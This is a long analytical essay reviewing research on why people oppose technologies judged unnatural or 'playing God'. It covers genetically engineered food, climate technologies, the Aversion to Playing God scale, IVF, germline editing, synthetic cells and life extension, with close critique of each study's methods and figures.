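Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, studied nationally representative samples totalling 1,599 people in three countries. Among opponents of genetically engineered food, 93.1 percent in France, 87.4 percent in Germany and 81.3 percent in the United States were consequence-insensitive, meaning that they opposed it whatever the consequences. Compared with other opponents, they felt the issue was more important to them personally, were less willing to eat the food, and were more supportive of restrictions and more willing to take part in activism.

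The new survey is evidence against part of the criticism. People who agreed with the statement were also firmer in refusing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it, so their agreement was not mere confusion. But people convinced that the food was dangerous would say the same things. The survey identifies a large group of committed opponents and does not show how many of them would change their minds if they came to believe in the benefits.

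### Disgust or fear

Royzman and his colleagues also doubted that disgust was the right name for what opponents feel. In everyday English, people call many things disgusting that do not make them feel sick, such as rudeness and political corruption. Scott and colleagues had guarded against this by letting some participants choose between pictures of a disgusted face and an angry one, and more chose the disgusted face. But participants had no option to choose a frightened face.

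Another result from Scott and colleagues suggests that participants did use the word "disgust" broadly. In three of the four stories, people reported more disgust when the person eating the food did not know that scientists had modified it. Nausea at the food itself should not depend on what the eater knows, and Scott and colleagues suspected that participants were reacting to companies deceiving their customers.

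Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, therefore measured the feelings separately. They gave 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania a list of seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or finding mould on leftovers. In one session, the students rated how disgusting each event was. In another, three weeks before or after, they rated specific reactions to the same events, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the later session, they completed a seemingly unrelated survey of political attitudes, which asked whether modified food should be restricted whatever its benefits. The delays made it harder for the students to guess the study's purpose.

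Absolute opposition correlated at 0.25 with ratings of how disgusting the events were, which confirmed the earlier finding, but at only 0.03 with the bodily signs of disgust (nausea, gagging and loss of appetite). It also correlated at 0.25 with feeling creeped out. Most students in a follow-up survey understood "creeped out" as unease about a possible threat, so Royzman and colleagues concluded that the opposition came from a kind of fear. Feeling creeped out also predicted absolute opposition to new technologies more generally, in a combined measure that included nuclear power and embryonic stem cell research.

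The evidence for fear is weaker than the evidence against nausea. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the differences between people and rests on a single question. The researchers also treated wanting to run away as a sign of fear, but it was unrelated to opposition to modified food. They could reply that people run from definite dangers and feel creeped out by uncertain ones. Opposition was more closely related to traditionalism (0.29) and concern about moral purity (0.35) than to any of the feelings.

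Inbar and Scott replied in 2018 that nausea is not essential to disgust as modern researchers understand it, and that most of the seven events had nothing to do with eating. They also presented new evidence that people mainly felt disgust when they thought about modified food. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (2018), Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues answered that researchers routinely use nausea and gagging to tell disgust from other feelings. The seven events had provoked those reactions about as strongly as any others. In Cusimano and colleagues' own data, people often felt worry and suspicion about modified food but almost never disgust.

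This dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, and more surveys will not settle that part. The rest matters because worry and suspicion are reactions to possible harm. If opponents are mainly worried, their opposition is closer to instrumental than it first appeared, and information might reduce it. Royzman and colleagues suggest making genetic engineering seem less strange by explaining how it works, instead of listing its benefits.

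### From burgers to climate technologies

Researchers have since asked whether perceived naturalness also affects support for technologies meant to limit climate change, such as cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. In *Perceived naturalness predicts public support for sustainable protein technology*, Gonzalez Coffin, Eichhorst and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,005 people in the United States. Each person read about six kinds of burger and rated three of them on scales from 0 to 100.

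Cultured beef had the lowest average scores for both naturalness (34) and support (49). Across all the burgers, each point of perceived naturalness went with 0.39 points more support. When the researchers added perceived risks and benefits to the calculation, that figure dropped to 0.09, while each point of perceived benefit went with 0.81 points more support. They took this to mean that people support natural-seeming food partly because they think it is safer and more beneficial.

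The figures may exaggerate the role of benefits, because the questions overlapped. Someone who agrees that a burger is "beneficial to society" has already nearly agreed that "society should support this". The measure of naturalness had a similar problem, since it included whether the burger relied on science-based technology.

In July 2026, a team with some of the same members published *Naturalness catalyzes public support for carbon dioxide removal and low-carbon energy technologies* (Gonzalez-Coffin, Attari and colleagues, 2026), a study of six ways of removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and four low-carbon energy sources. The ten technologies ranged from tree planting and solar power to nuclear energy and direct air capture, in which machines filter carbon dioxide from the air.

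About 1,000 Americans said whether they would support using tax money for a large programme of each kind, and rated how natural, risky, beneficial, frightening and familiar each technology seemed. The more natural a technology seemed to them, the more they supported it and the less risky and frightening they thought it. Nautilus' *How Our Attraction to Natural Fixes Can Stymie Climate Progress* (2026) reports that support was more closely associated with naturalness than with risk, benefit, fear or familiarity. According to Politis' *People Back Climate Solutions That Feel More Natural, Study Finds*, naturalness remained the strongest predictor of support after the researchers allowed for other factors.

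For burgers, perceived benefit was by far the stronger predictor. People may find the benefits of a climate technology harder to judge because they can't taste them or see them on a label, so they may rely more on whether the technology seems natural. That would match Scott's finding about unfamiliar brands. But the two surveys also asked different questions, which alone could have changed which predictor was stronger.

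Neither survey can establish that naturalness causes support. People who already like solar power may call it natural because they like it. Trees and direct air capture differ in many ways besides naturalness, including their cost, who would plant or build them and how long people have known about them. Statistical analysis can adjust only for the differences that researchers measured.

### What happens when only the description changes

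In their second study, Gonzalez-Coffin and colleagues used either natural or artificial comparisons to describe the same technologies to a separate group of participants. The technologies were solar energy, tree planting, nuclear energy and direct air capture. One description compared direct air capture to the way plants take in carbon dioxide through their leaves, while another presented it as an industrial process that extracts the gas with synthetic filters. Participants who read the natural comparisons supported the technologies more, thought them less risky and more beneficial, and felt more positive about them than those who read the artificial ones.

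The cost of the machines, the companies that would build them and the amount of carbon they would remove did not vary between the descriptions, so none of these can explain the difference in support. The researchers also chose which comparison each participant read, so participants cannot have called the technology natural only because they already liked it. This is the main thing the experiment adds to the surveys.

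The effect was smaller for solar energy, perhaps because people already know what solar panels are and pay less attention to descriptions of them. If so, descriptions will matter most for the newest technologies, which few people have settled opinions about.

However, a comparison with leaves may make a machine easier to understand or bring something pleasant to mind, as well as making it seem natural, while "synthetic filters" may suggest chemicals and waste. The experiment compared natural descriptions with artificial ones, so the gap could arise because the natural comparison raised support, the artificial one lowered it, or both.

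The comparisons had an especially large effect on support among people with a stronger aversion to tampering with nature, meaning discomfort with human interference in the natural world. This suggests that the leaves did not work only by being pleasant or easy to picture, because people who dislike tampering would then have little reason to respond more than others.

The study of burgers had found a similar pattern. Among people with a relatively strong aversion to tampering, each additional point of perceived naturalness went with 0.43 points more support, compared with 0.32 among people with a relatively weak one. Aversion to tampering did not by itself predict lower support for the burgers; its relationship to support depended on how natural a person thought a particular burger was. In an earlier online experiment with 980 American adults, Kim Wolske and colleagues also found that support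 for methods of removing carbon dioxide depended partly on how much each seemed to tamper with nature. People with a strong aversion to tampering tend to be less favourable to geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate.

The scale that measures this aversion, though, mixes instrumental reasons, which concern effects, with ideational reasons, which concern what is proper. Its statements include both that people who promote technological fixes for environmental problems underestimate the risks and that humans "have no right to meddle with the natural environment". Good evidence of safety should reassure only people who are worried about risks.

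The experiment also raises a practical problem for anyone promoting these technologies, because a favourable description can increase support even if the machine works no differently. In the University of Michigan's *Clearing the air* (2026), the study's first author, Sarah Gonzalez-Coffin, says that the team is not recommending greenwashing, and that communicators could draw on the technologies' actual features. Direct air capture takes carbon dioxide from the air, as leaves do, but this comparison omits the machinery, energy and gas storage it needs.

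Political views made less difference than the researchers expected. Conservatives were less supportive of the burgers overall, and political beliefs also predicted support for the climate technologies. But perceived naturalness mattered to a similar extent for people on the left and the right. Kaitlin Raimi, who worked on the climate study and helped develop the scale for aversion to tampering, said this contradicts a common stereotype that people on the left are especially concerned about what is natural.

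Scott noticed in her research on modified food that opposition was not strongly related to political ideology, and suspected that the left and right had different reasons for it. People on the left may feel that they are part of nature and object to harming it, while people on the right may regard nature as God's creation, which humans should look after, and object to scientists "playing God". She based this conjecture partly on unpublished pilot studies.

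## Measuring the aversion to playing God

Scott's conjecture leaves open who objects to scientists "playing God" and whether the objection affects people's behavior. Sunstein had proposed "do not play God" as a moral heuristic without testing it, and psychologists had largely ignored the idea. In *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, Waytz and Young (2019) made the first systematic attempt to measure this aversion, using seven studies with about 3,700 American participants.

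They adapted the science writer Philip Ball's definition of playing God as humans taking on powers beyond their station or beyond their ability to control. Like the scale for aversion to tampering with nature, this definition mixes concerns about what is proper with concerns about effects.

### Which practices seem to involve playing God

In the first study, 164 people considered 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans and testing a fetus for desirable characteristics. Half of them rated how much each procedure involved playing God, and the other half rated how morally acceptable it was, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other. The more a procedure seemed like playing God to the first group, the less acceptable the second group tended to find it, with a correlation of -0.50.

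This correlation is imprecise because it compares only 19 averages, and the data are compatible with a true correlation from about -0.06 to -0.78. The correlation is also across procedures, not people, so it cannot show that the people who see cloning as playing God are the same people who condemn it.

To compare individuals, Waytz and Young asked 365 people how much each of four practices involved playing God and how acceptable it was. Their definition of playing God, from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, covers pretending to be all-powerful, trying to control people or events, and interfering in matters outside the appropriate sphere of human influence. For all four practices, people who saw more playing God tended to find the practice less acceptable. The correlation was -0.45 for genetically modified organisms, -0.43 for childhood vaccines, -0.25 for military drones and -0.17 for technologies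 that contribute to climate change.

Perceptions of playing God account for about 20 percent of the differences in people's moral judgments of modified organisms, but only 3 percent for climate-altering technologies. Burning fossil fuels changes nature on an enormous scale, so the accusation of playing God must depend on more than the scale of the interference. Intention may matter too, since people who drive cars are not trying to change the climate.

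The dictionary definition is already critical because it describes something as outside the "appropriate" sphere of human influence. A person who objects to vaccines for some other reason may therefore agree that they involve playing God to express disapproval. Participants also rated playing God before they rated morality, which may have encouraged them to make the two ratings consistent. Waytz and Young acknowledge that people may use the idea to justify a judgment they have already made.

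### The APG scale

Waytz and Young then wrote a questionnaire, the Aversion to Playing God (APG) scale, to measure how strongly a person objects to playing God in general. People rate their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 6, and their score is the average. In paraphrase, the statements are:

- It troubles me when people try to take God's role.
- Playing God is morally wrong.
- It is best to leave control of some situations to a higher power.
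- People should be free to intervene in everything, even where God has a part (scored in reverse).
- God is a better judge of life and death than humans are.
- A non-human authority should govern some areas of life.
- Some matters lie beyond the reach of human influence.

People's answers to the seven statements were highly consistent, at about 0.91 on a measure with a maximum of 1. But four of the statements name God and another refers to a higher power, so belief in God could itself make the answers consistent. An atheist who is horrified by cloning may get a low score because they cannot easily agree that God should decide about life and death. A believer may agree with that statement out of ordinary piety, without having any view about science.

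A different problem with the last statement is that someone could agree with it as a plain fact, thinking of earthquakes or the orbits of the planets.

### Funding and donations

Waytz and Young asked 304 people how they would fund various US government agencies, to test whether the scale predicts decisions about science. People with higher scores favoured less money for the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research (a correlation of -0.30). Scores did not predict funding for six other agencies, including the Department of Labor and the Library of Congress. People with higher scores favoured somewhat more money for the Department of Defense and the federal prisons, so they were not simply against government spending. Religion and politics did not account for the National Science Foundation result.

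Those choices cost the participants nothing. In the next study, 275 people received a 30-cent bonus, which they could keep or give to stem cell research or to Cure Violence, a charity that tries to reduce gun violence. Just over half kept the full amount. People with higher APG scores gave slightly less to stem cell research (-0.13).

This result is fragile because leaving out eleven people who gave unusually large amounts to one charity or the other changes which findings are statistically significant. Waytz and Young kept these people because they had decided beforehand not to exclude outliers, and they got the same results when they reduced the influence of extreme values. Political views and APG scores also overlapped in predicting these donations, and neither clearly improved on the prediction from the other alone.

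Another 306 people divided 30 cents between two organisations that fight vitamin A deficiency. The International Rice Research Institute promotes "golden rice", a genetically modified crop, while Helen Keller International uses another method. Waytz and Young told participants that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it, but people with higher APG scores still gave relatively less to the rice institute (-0.13).

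Scores for aversion to playing God (APG) account for less than 2 percent of the differences in giving, and their association with donations was no longer statistically significant once Waytz and Young adjusted for politics, religiosity and belief in God together. They argue that these factors cannot explain the result, because politics and religiosity were unrelated to donations, and belief in God did not predict donations beyond what APG scores did. But if neither belief in God nor the aversion clearly predicts donations once the other is taken into account, the study cannot separate the two explanations.

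The result also doesn't show that people were indifferent to benefits. Some of those who gave less to the rice institute may have doubted the benefits, as many of the apparent absolutists in Royzman's studies did.

### New procedures and established ones

If playing God means assuming new powers, the objection should be stronger for a new procedure than for one already in use. To test this, Waytz and Young told 494 people about two procedures for manipulating processes in human cells. They gave few details so participants would not think of a technology they already had opinions about. The established procedure had known risks, and the new one reduced them. Someone who cared only about those risks would prefer the new procedure.

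Participants thought the new procedure involved slightly more playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and was slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). They still found both procedures acceptable on the whole.

Waytz and Young report an effect size of d = 0.32 for the difference in acceptability, which falls between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). However, the gap of 0.18 points is only about a tenth of the standard deviation of people's ratings. The published figure is larger because each person rated both procedures, and the calculation accounts for how consistently people rated one below the other.

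The result might only reflect a general preference for whatever already exists. Waytz and Young therefore repeated the experiment with 903 people and added a field in which humans clearly have authority. They randomly assigned each participant to read about either the two cell procedures or an established and a new practice for sentencing drug offenders.

| Practice | Playing God (1 to 7) | Moral acceptability (1 to 7) |
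|---|---|---|
| Established cell procedure | 3.51 | 5.21 |
| New cell procedure | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Established sentencing practice | 2.66 | 4.70 |
| New sentencing practice | 2.64 | 4.96 |

The results for the cell procedures were much the same as before. In sentencing, novelty did not affect how much people saw a practice as playing God, and they found the new practice more acceptable than the old one. A simple preference for the status quo cannot explain both results. Waytz and Young conclude that novelty makes a practice seem more like playing God mainly in fields where people believe a higher, non-human force is in control.

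Risk is harder to rule out because, although participants read that the new procedure reduced the known risks, a new treatment may have undiscovered side effects. Waytz and Young point out that uncertainty alone cannot explain the result, since the new sentencing practice was also unfamiliar but did not seem more like playing God. However, unforeseen effects inside the body may be more frightening and harder to reverse than those of a sentencing practice.

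Participants may also have wanted to change how courts sentence drug offenders, since they rated the established practice the least acceptable of the four. The experiment included only one pair of practices from each field, so it cannot show whether people treat science and law differently in general. Seeing the two versions together may have exaggerated the contrast, as in the survey of paired harms.

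APG scores predicted judgments of the cell procedures much better than they predicted donations. In the first of the two experiments, their correlation with acceptability was -0.48 for both the new procedure and the established one. People with a strong aversion to playing God therefore disapproved more of both procedures but were no more sensitive to novelty than other people.

In the second experiment, APG scores were unrelated to judgments of the established sentencing practice and only weakly related to judgments of the new one (-0.14). This is some of the best evidence that the scale does not simply identify people who disapprove of everything.

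### Recalling a case of playing God

If novelty is part of the problem, reminding people that humans already play God might make them more accepting. In their last study, Waytz and Young asked some participants to describe a time when they had played God. Others described a time when someone they knew or had met had done so, and a control group described making a meal. Everyone then rated the 19 procedures from the first study.

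Average acceptability was 3.82 in the control group, 4.06 among people who recalled playing God themselves and 4.04 among those who recalled someone else doing it. The difference between the two recall groups combined and the control group was small (d = 0.20). Waytz and Young had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable result afterwards.

The researchers suggest that the exercise made playing God seem less new or less risky. But fewer than a quarter of the examples in either group involved science. One person remembered killing some garden insects as a child and sparing others, another remembered giving birth, and another said that running a small business sometimes felt like playing God. Perhaps the exercise made the idea of playing God seem more ordinary without changing how new the procedures seemed. The acceptability ratings cannot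 distinguish between these explanations.

The exclusions raise a more serious doubt, because the analysis left out everyone who said they had been unable to write an example. Of the original 890 people, 217 remained in the group that recalled their own case, 208 in the group that recalled someone else's, and 318 in the control group. The control group had to recall making a meal, which almost anyone can do, so nearly all of the 147 exclusions probably came from the two playing-God groups. Those groups would then have lost about a quarter of their members.

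People who cannot think of a time when they or anyone they know played God may take the idea more seriously and judge procedures such as cloning more strictly. Removing them from two groups while similar people stayed in the control group would raise average acceptance in those two groups even if the writing had no effect.

Waytz and Young address this in one sentence, citing supplementary analyses to say that the unequal numbers do not account for the effect. By a rough calculation, exclusions alone could produce the result only if the excluded people had rated the procedures at about 3.2 on average, nearly a full point below those who remained. That is a large gap, but a smaller one could still explain part of the effect. The best check would be to compare all 890 people in their original groups, since those without an example rated the procedures too.

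### Religion and the wording of the scale

Waytz and Young argue that the aversion to playing God is distinct from religious conviction. In most of their studies, the aversion still predicted judgments of science after they adjusted for how religious people were and how strongly they believed in God. They also found no association between the aversion and religion in a pilot study or in a study of four practices, including drones and vaccines.

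The aversion still correlates strongly with belief in God in most of the studies, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports in *Human Exceptionalism Stifles Progress*, published in Nautilus. The study of drones and vaccines did not use the APG scale, which Waytz and Young had not yet developed, so part of the correlation may come from the scale's wording.

Lombrozo describes two nationally representative surveys with more than 2,800 respondents. Between 35 and 49 percent of those who did not believe in God still agreed that people should respect nature because God created it. But non-believers made up only 2 to 3 percent of the respondents, or fewer than a hundred people, and some of those who agreed may have meant only that people should respect nature.

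Adjusting for two general questions about religion may also miss the beliefs that matter most. DuBois, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Religious factors predict support for genomic medicine*, surveyed 4,939 American adults about six activities, including genetic testing, gene editing and stem cell research. After they adjusted for age, education, politics and other characteristics, support differed little between religious groups, even when the comparison included atheists and agnostics.

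Specific beliefs were more informative. Among religious and spiritual respondents, acceptance of evolution was the strongest predictor of support. The values of their spiritual communities, such as views on reproduction and the end of life, also mattered. People who call themselves equally religious can therefore have very different views of genetic technology for religious reasons.

*Which religious and personal characteristics predict attitudes toward gene editing?* (Solomon, Chin and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to measure concern about gene editing with five statements, one of which was that it is wrong because it is like playing God. On a scale from 1 to 7, Muslims (4.97) and evangelical Protestants (4.76) were the most concerned and atheists (3.95) the least. Concern correlated more strongly with distrust of the healthcare system (0.35) than with the belief that God controls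 everything (0.21). The other statements covered worries such as unknown side effects, so these figures do not isolate the objection to playing God.

Religion can also make people more willing to intervene. Waytz and Young note that some traditions treat God as the sole creator, while Lutheranism teaches believers to carry out God's will through their own actions. Both attitudes appear in *Dutch Christian Faith Leaders Deliberating Human Germline Gene Editing*, a study of views on altering genes that pass to future generations. Opponents more often spoke of people wanting to "play God" or sit on God's throne. Some supporters stressed that God had given humans intellect and medical knowledge to use well.

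According to *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications*, secular critics of synthetic biology are more likely than theologians to raise the argument about playing God. The Dutch interviews suggest that this pattern does not hold for every religious leader or every technology.

*God or the Machine?* (2026) linked greater religiosity to more negative attitudes towards AI, both in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and among 411 religious Americans. In the American survey, the researchers considered aversion to playing God as one of three possible explanations. They concluded that moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may partly explain the link.

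In a sample of 695 Americans, Zheng, Law, Young and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that the more religious people were, the more often they sought moral advice from chatbots. The main explanation in their analysis was that religious people seek moral guidance from more sources in general. The two studies do not contradict each other, because people can ask a chatbot for advice and still feel threatened by AI. But they show that religiosity is a poor substitute for a direct measure of the aversion to playing God.

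### Politics and naturalness

Conservative politics does not explain the aversion well either. Waytz and Young found that its relation to political views varied between studies, with little association in two of the national surveys they analysed, and concluded that both liberals and conservatives have the aversion. But their stem cell study could not clearly separate the effect of the aversion from that of politics, and Solomon and colleagues found that conservatives were somewhat more concerned about gene editing (a correlation of 0.20).

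The aversion also differs in principle from a preference for the natural. In their pilot study, Waytz and Young found that people regarded emitting carbon monoxide while driving as tampering with nature but not as playing God, and airline executives conspiring to fix prices as playing God but not as tampering with nature. The executives do nothing unnatural, but they exercise a lot of control over other people. The result for military drones also suggests that an objection to playing God need not involve nature.

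The two attitudes are harder to separate in judgments of biotechnology. Raimi, Wolske and colleagues, who developed the scale for aversion to tampering with nature, report that scores on it are related to aversion to playing God, naturalness preference, disgust sensitivity, trust in technology and concern about purity. Waytz and Young found a modest link between scores for aversion to playing God and the belief that the world has a natural order that people should not violate.

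Waytz and Young describe adjusting for religion, belief in God and politics, but not for naturalness preference. The APG scale may therefore predict little about attitudes to cloning or modified food beyond what a measure of naturalness preference would predict. Researchers could test this by giving the same people both scales and checking whether each one predicts their judgments after adjusting for the other.

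### Evidence from outside the United States

Waytz and Young surveyed only US residents, all online, and the average age in each study was between 29 and 37. They accept that people in non-Western societies might not see the same acts as playing God. They mention scholars who think cloning troubles Hindus and Buddhists less because it fits with reincarnation. In Islam, a strict reading of the doctrine of God's oneness would forbid playing God, but the Sufi tradition allows people to take on divine traits so that God can act through them.

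Waytz (2019), in *Measures and Materials*, offered the APG scale to other researchers. Later studies have mostly used the scale or the idea in new surveys and have not repeated the experiments on novelty and recall. Much of the research from other countries concerns religiosity in general. For example, *The genetic technologies questionnaire in the Greek-speaking population* found that more religious participants judged genetic technologies to be morally worse. The Chilean survey on AI also measured religiosity, and the same researchers examined aversion to playing God only in their American sample.

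## Creating, altering and prolonging life

Waytz and Young found that people judge a new medical procedure slightly more harshly than an established one, but their experiments compared the two at a single moment. In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and then place the embryo in the womb, shows how opinion can change over decades. Locke (2020), in *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, recalls that many critics attacked the 1978 birth of Louise Brown, the first "test-tube baby", as unnatural or as usurping God's role. Most Americans now consider IVF morally acceptable.

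### Opinion of IVF since 1978

According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a majority of Americans told the Harris poll in 1969 that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In a Gallup poll from August 1978, days after Brown's birth, 60 percent of Americans favoured IVF and 28 percent opposed it (Kiefer 2003, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*). Just over half said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

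*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 14 Australian polls that each asked about 1,000 people the same question. In 2024, Gallup asked Americans whether IVF was morally acceptable (*Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*).

| Date | Country | What people approved of | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1978 | United States | IVF, because it lets infertile couples have a child | 60% |
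| July 1981 | Australia | IVF for infertile married couples | 77% |
| July 1982 to January 1997 | Australia | The same | 75% (average) |
| October 2000 to November 2001 | Australia | The same | 86% (average) |
| May 2024 | United States | IVF, as morally acceptable | 82% |

Reason's article says the birth of a healthy girl turned revulsion into approval. But the 1969 and 1978 polls asked different questions, so they cannot show how many people changed their minds. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* argues that most of the public never shared the hostile reaction of 1978. If so, opinion has changed less than the history of the controversy suggests.

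The 1978 poll is also a poor measure of how many people objected to IVF as unnatural. Gallup asked people whether they opposed it because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would help couples who could not otherwise have a child. People who feared for the baby's health or objected to the loss of embryos had no separate answer to choose.

### Safety, familiarity and moral views

In 1978, doctors still debated whether IVF could produce a normal baby. By 2003, Kiefer notes, more than a million IVF babies had been born. In Australia, nearly two in every 100 babies came from IVF, and Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this number, together with frequent discussion in the media, may explain the rise in approval. Each healthy child was evidence that IVF was safe and also made it more familiar, so the polls can't be used to separate the effect of safety from that of familiarity.

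Most Australians approved of IVF before it had a long record. Approval was already 77 percent in 1981, when the country's first IVF babies had only recently been born. It fell by 8 percentage points within a year, even though people were hearing more about the technique. Kovacs and colleagues think bad publicity about discarded embryos may have been responsible.

That objection has lasted. In the 2024 poll, only 49 percent of Americans considered it moral to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF, and 43 percent disagreed. IVF itself was acceptable to 63 percent of weekly churchgoers and 91 percent of people who seldom or never attend services. Gallup's published results do not show how many of those who reject IVF think it unnatural.

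Moral views changed too, at least about who should become a parent. In 1993, 18 percent of Australians approved of giving single women access to donor sperm, and 7 percent approved of its use by lesbian women. By October 2000, these figures had risen to 38 and 31 percent. Donor sperm is as natural and safe for unmarried women as for married women, so more accepting views of families probably explain much of the rise.

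Australians' approval of donating spare embryos to other couples rose from 45 percent in 1982 to 65 percent in 1993, while the undecided share fell from 25 percent to 5 percent and disapproval stayed at 30 percent. Familiarity may have helped undecided people reach a view without reducing overall opposition. The polls questioned different people each time, so some opponents may still have changed their minds.

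Cloning shows that time alone does not bring acceptance. In May 2026, only 27 percent of Americans considered cloning animals morally acceptable, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded, and a majority called cloning humans wrong. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* also reports a record low for birth control (83 percent), so the latest fall may partly reflect a wider change in moral attitudes. But cloning has never been popular in these polls, even though most people have known of it for decades. One difference from IVF is that many people know a child born through IVF, while few know anyone whom cloning has helped.

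### Editing embryos to prevent disease or enhance traits

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so later generations can inherit the change. Most countries prohibit using it to start a pregnancy. *Dutch Christian Faith Leaders Deliberating Human Germline Gene Editing* cites large surveys from 2016 to 2022 in which about 60 percent of people typically supported editing to prevent severe disease. In some of these surveys, about 30 percent supported using it for enhancement, especially to raise intelligence.

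Scientists would alter the embryo whether they wanted to prevent a severe disease or raise intelligence, and might use the same tools. If people cared only about whether humans had interfered with reproduction, they would judge the two uses alike, so something else must explain why they don't. Preventing a severe disease spares a child suffering, and people may think this justifies risks that raising intelligence does not. They may also expect enhancement to give the children of the rich a further advantage.

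Another sense of "natural" could still contribute to the gap. A child whose parents had a disease gene replaced would carry a version that healthy people already have, so in Siipi's terms the child would be unnatural in history but natural in properties. A child with abilities beyond the normal human range would be unnatural in both. The surveys do not show which values led people to their answers, so they cannot show how much this matters.

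Even editing meant to prevent disease has opponents. Locke describes a review of academic articles that identified 79 reasons against altering the germline, most of them about the safety of the child or of later generations. Thirteen of the articles raised the objection that scientists would be "playing God". This count shows what scholars write about, which may differ from what worries the public.

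Locke explains that "playing God" can refer to a danger. On one reading, people would gain God's power to design children without God's wisdom or love, and might pass on harmful genes by mistake. Proof that scientists could edit embryos safely would weaken this objection, but it would not satisfy critics who believe that forming the human genome should be left to God, even if editing spared a child from sickle cell anaemia.

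Choosing embryos by genetic score can help separate some of these concerns. A clinic combines the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate each embryo's risk of conditions such as heart disease, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. This alters no genes, so people who object mainly to tampering should find it more acceptable than editing. People who object to designing children, favouring the rich or discarding embryos should be troubled by both. A survey could test this by asking people about selection and editing for the same disease and the same enhancement.

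### Religious arguments on both sides

Dutch researchers interviewed 16 Christian leaders, some in 2019 and the others in 2024. Nine favoured editing embryos to prevent disease and seven opposed it. Both groups included people from conservative, moderate and liberal denominations, so a leader's general religious outlook did not determine their position. All 16 rejected enhancement.

Supporters mainly wanted to relieve suffering, and some based this on the command to love one's neighbour. One conservative Protestant was thinking of congregation members with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited condition. Eight of the nine supporters would allow editing only for serious conditions, though several admitted that the boundary was hard to draw. The ninth would remove mild conditions as well.

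Some of the leaders objected to interference as such, saying that nature should take its course, or that God alone is the creator and humans are only stewards. Others feared that parents would face painful choices, that society would become less willing to accept disabled people, or that only rich people and rich countries would benefit. One pointed out that the future child might have an opinion about the decision, which is an objection about consent. Many, including supporters, insisted on safety.

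Two leaders objected to creating the embryo outside the mother's body or to destroying those left over, but not in principle to changing an embryo's DNA. One of them, a conservative Catholic, thought a child should come from the physical union of its parents. This old objection to IVF was the leader's main objection to the newer technology.

They rejected enhancement largely out of concern for equality. They asked who would decide what an ideal human being is, and many feared a new form of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who is born. Some believed that all people have equal worth, whatever their talents, because God made them in his image. A person can believe this without thinking that natural things are better than artificial ones.

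The interviews distinguish these reasons much better than a poll with one question about approval would. They cannot show how common each reason is, because the researchers found participants through their own contacts and only 16 of the 42 people they invited took part. Twelve of the leaders said they would put supporting a person or couple in need ahead of their own views.

### Synthetic cells with a useful purpose

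Editing changes an existing embryo, but some scientists hope to build working cells from non-living molecules. If interfering with nature troubles people, making something close to life from scratch should trouble them greatly. *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications* (2025) reports a survey of 8,382 people in 13 European countries on their reactions to this prospect.

Each participant read one of three short stories. In the first, a man whose cancer treatment has stopped working accepts an injection of artificial cells that find and destroy the cancer. In the second, a government approves artificial cells that turn greenhouse gas into fuel, and in the third, the authorities approve cells that break down factory waste. Participants rated the decision and could explain their answer in their own words.

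Eighty-two percent of participants found the cancer treatment acceptable, and 7 percent found it unacceptable. The two environmental uses were acceptable to 68 to 69 percent and unacceptable to 10 to 12 percent. Many of the remaining participants gave a neutral answer.

The researchers then searched 7,770 written comments for words connected with nature, religion and the creation of life. In 31 comments (0.4 percent), people objected to interfering with nature, and in 165 (2.1 percent) they contrasted the artificial with the natural. Seven people mentioned God or religion. Practical concerns, such as side effects and the need for more information, appeared in 13 to 18 percent of responses.

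Few participants raised objections about nature, but only about one in ten rejected the use they read about. If everyone who raised nature or artificiality was among those opponents, such people would make up roughly a quarter of the group. Naturalness could therefore still be important to the minority who object, even though it hardly affects overall support.

The survey also never asked people directly whether synthetic cells were unnatural. Some may have thought so without mentioning it in a brief comment, and a search for particular words will miss some who expressed it differently. In an earlier American telephone survey that the researchers cite, more than a quarter of respondents agreed that creating artificial life is morally wrong. That question was explicitly about morality, while the European stories drew attention to cancer and pollution.

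The survey also does not prove that usefulness made people set aside their worries, because all three stories described something beneficial, with no useless or frivolous application for comparison. The stories also did not mention genes or living organisms. No comments used words about equality or justice, but the researchers warn that people might have raised social issues if asked about them.

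### Living to 120

Treatments that slow ageing raise the issue of naturalness differently because they would change the length of an existing life. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) reports a survey of 2,012 American adults about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-one percent thought the treatments would be bad for society, and 41 percent thought they would be good. Fifty-six percent would not want the treatments themselves, although 68 percent believed that most other people would.

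Pew asked separately about several possible objections:

| Statement about the treatments | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only wealthy people would have access | 66% | 33% |
| Scientists would offer them before fully understanding the health effects | 66% | 32% |
| Longer lives would strain natural resources | 66% | 31% |
| The treatments would be fundamentally unnatural | 58% | 37% |

More people agreed with each of the practical objections than called the treatments unnatural. People who thought the treatments would be good for society were less likely to call them unnatural, but overall opinion was more strongly connected with expectations about the economy. Seven in ten of those who thought the treatments would be good for society expected the economy to become more productive because people could work longer, compared with a quarter of those who thought the treatments would be bad.

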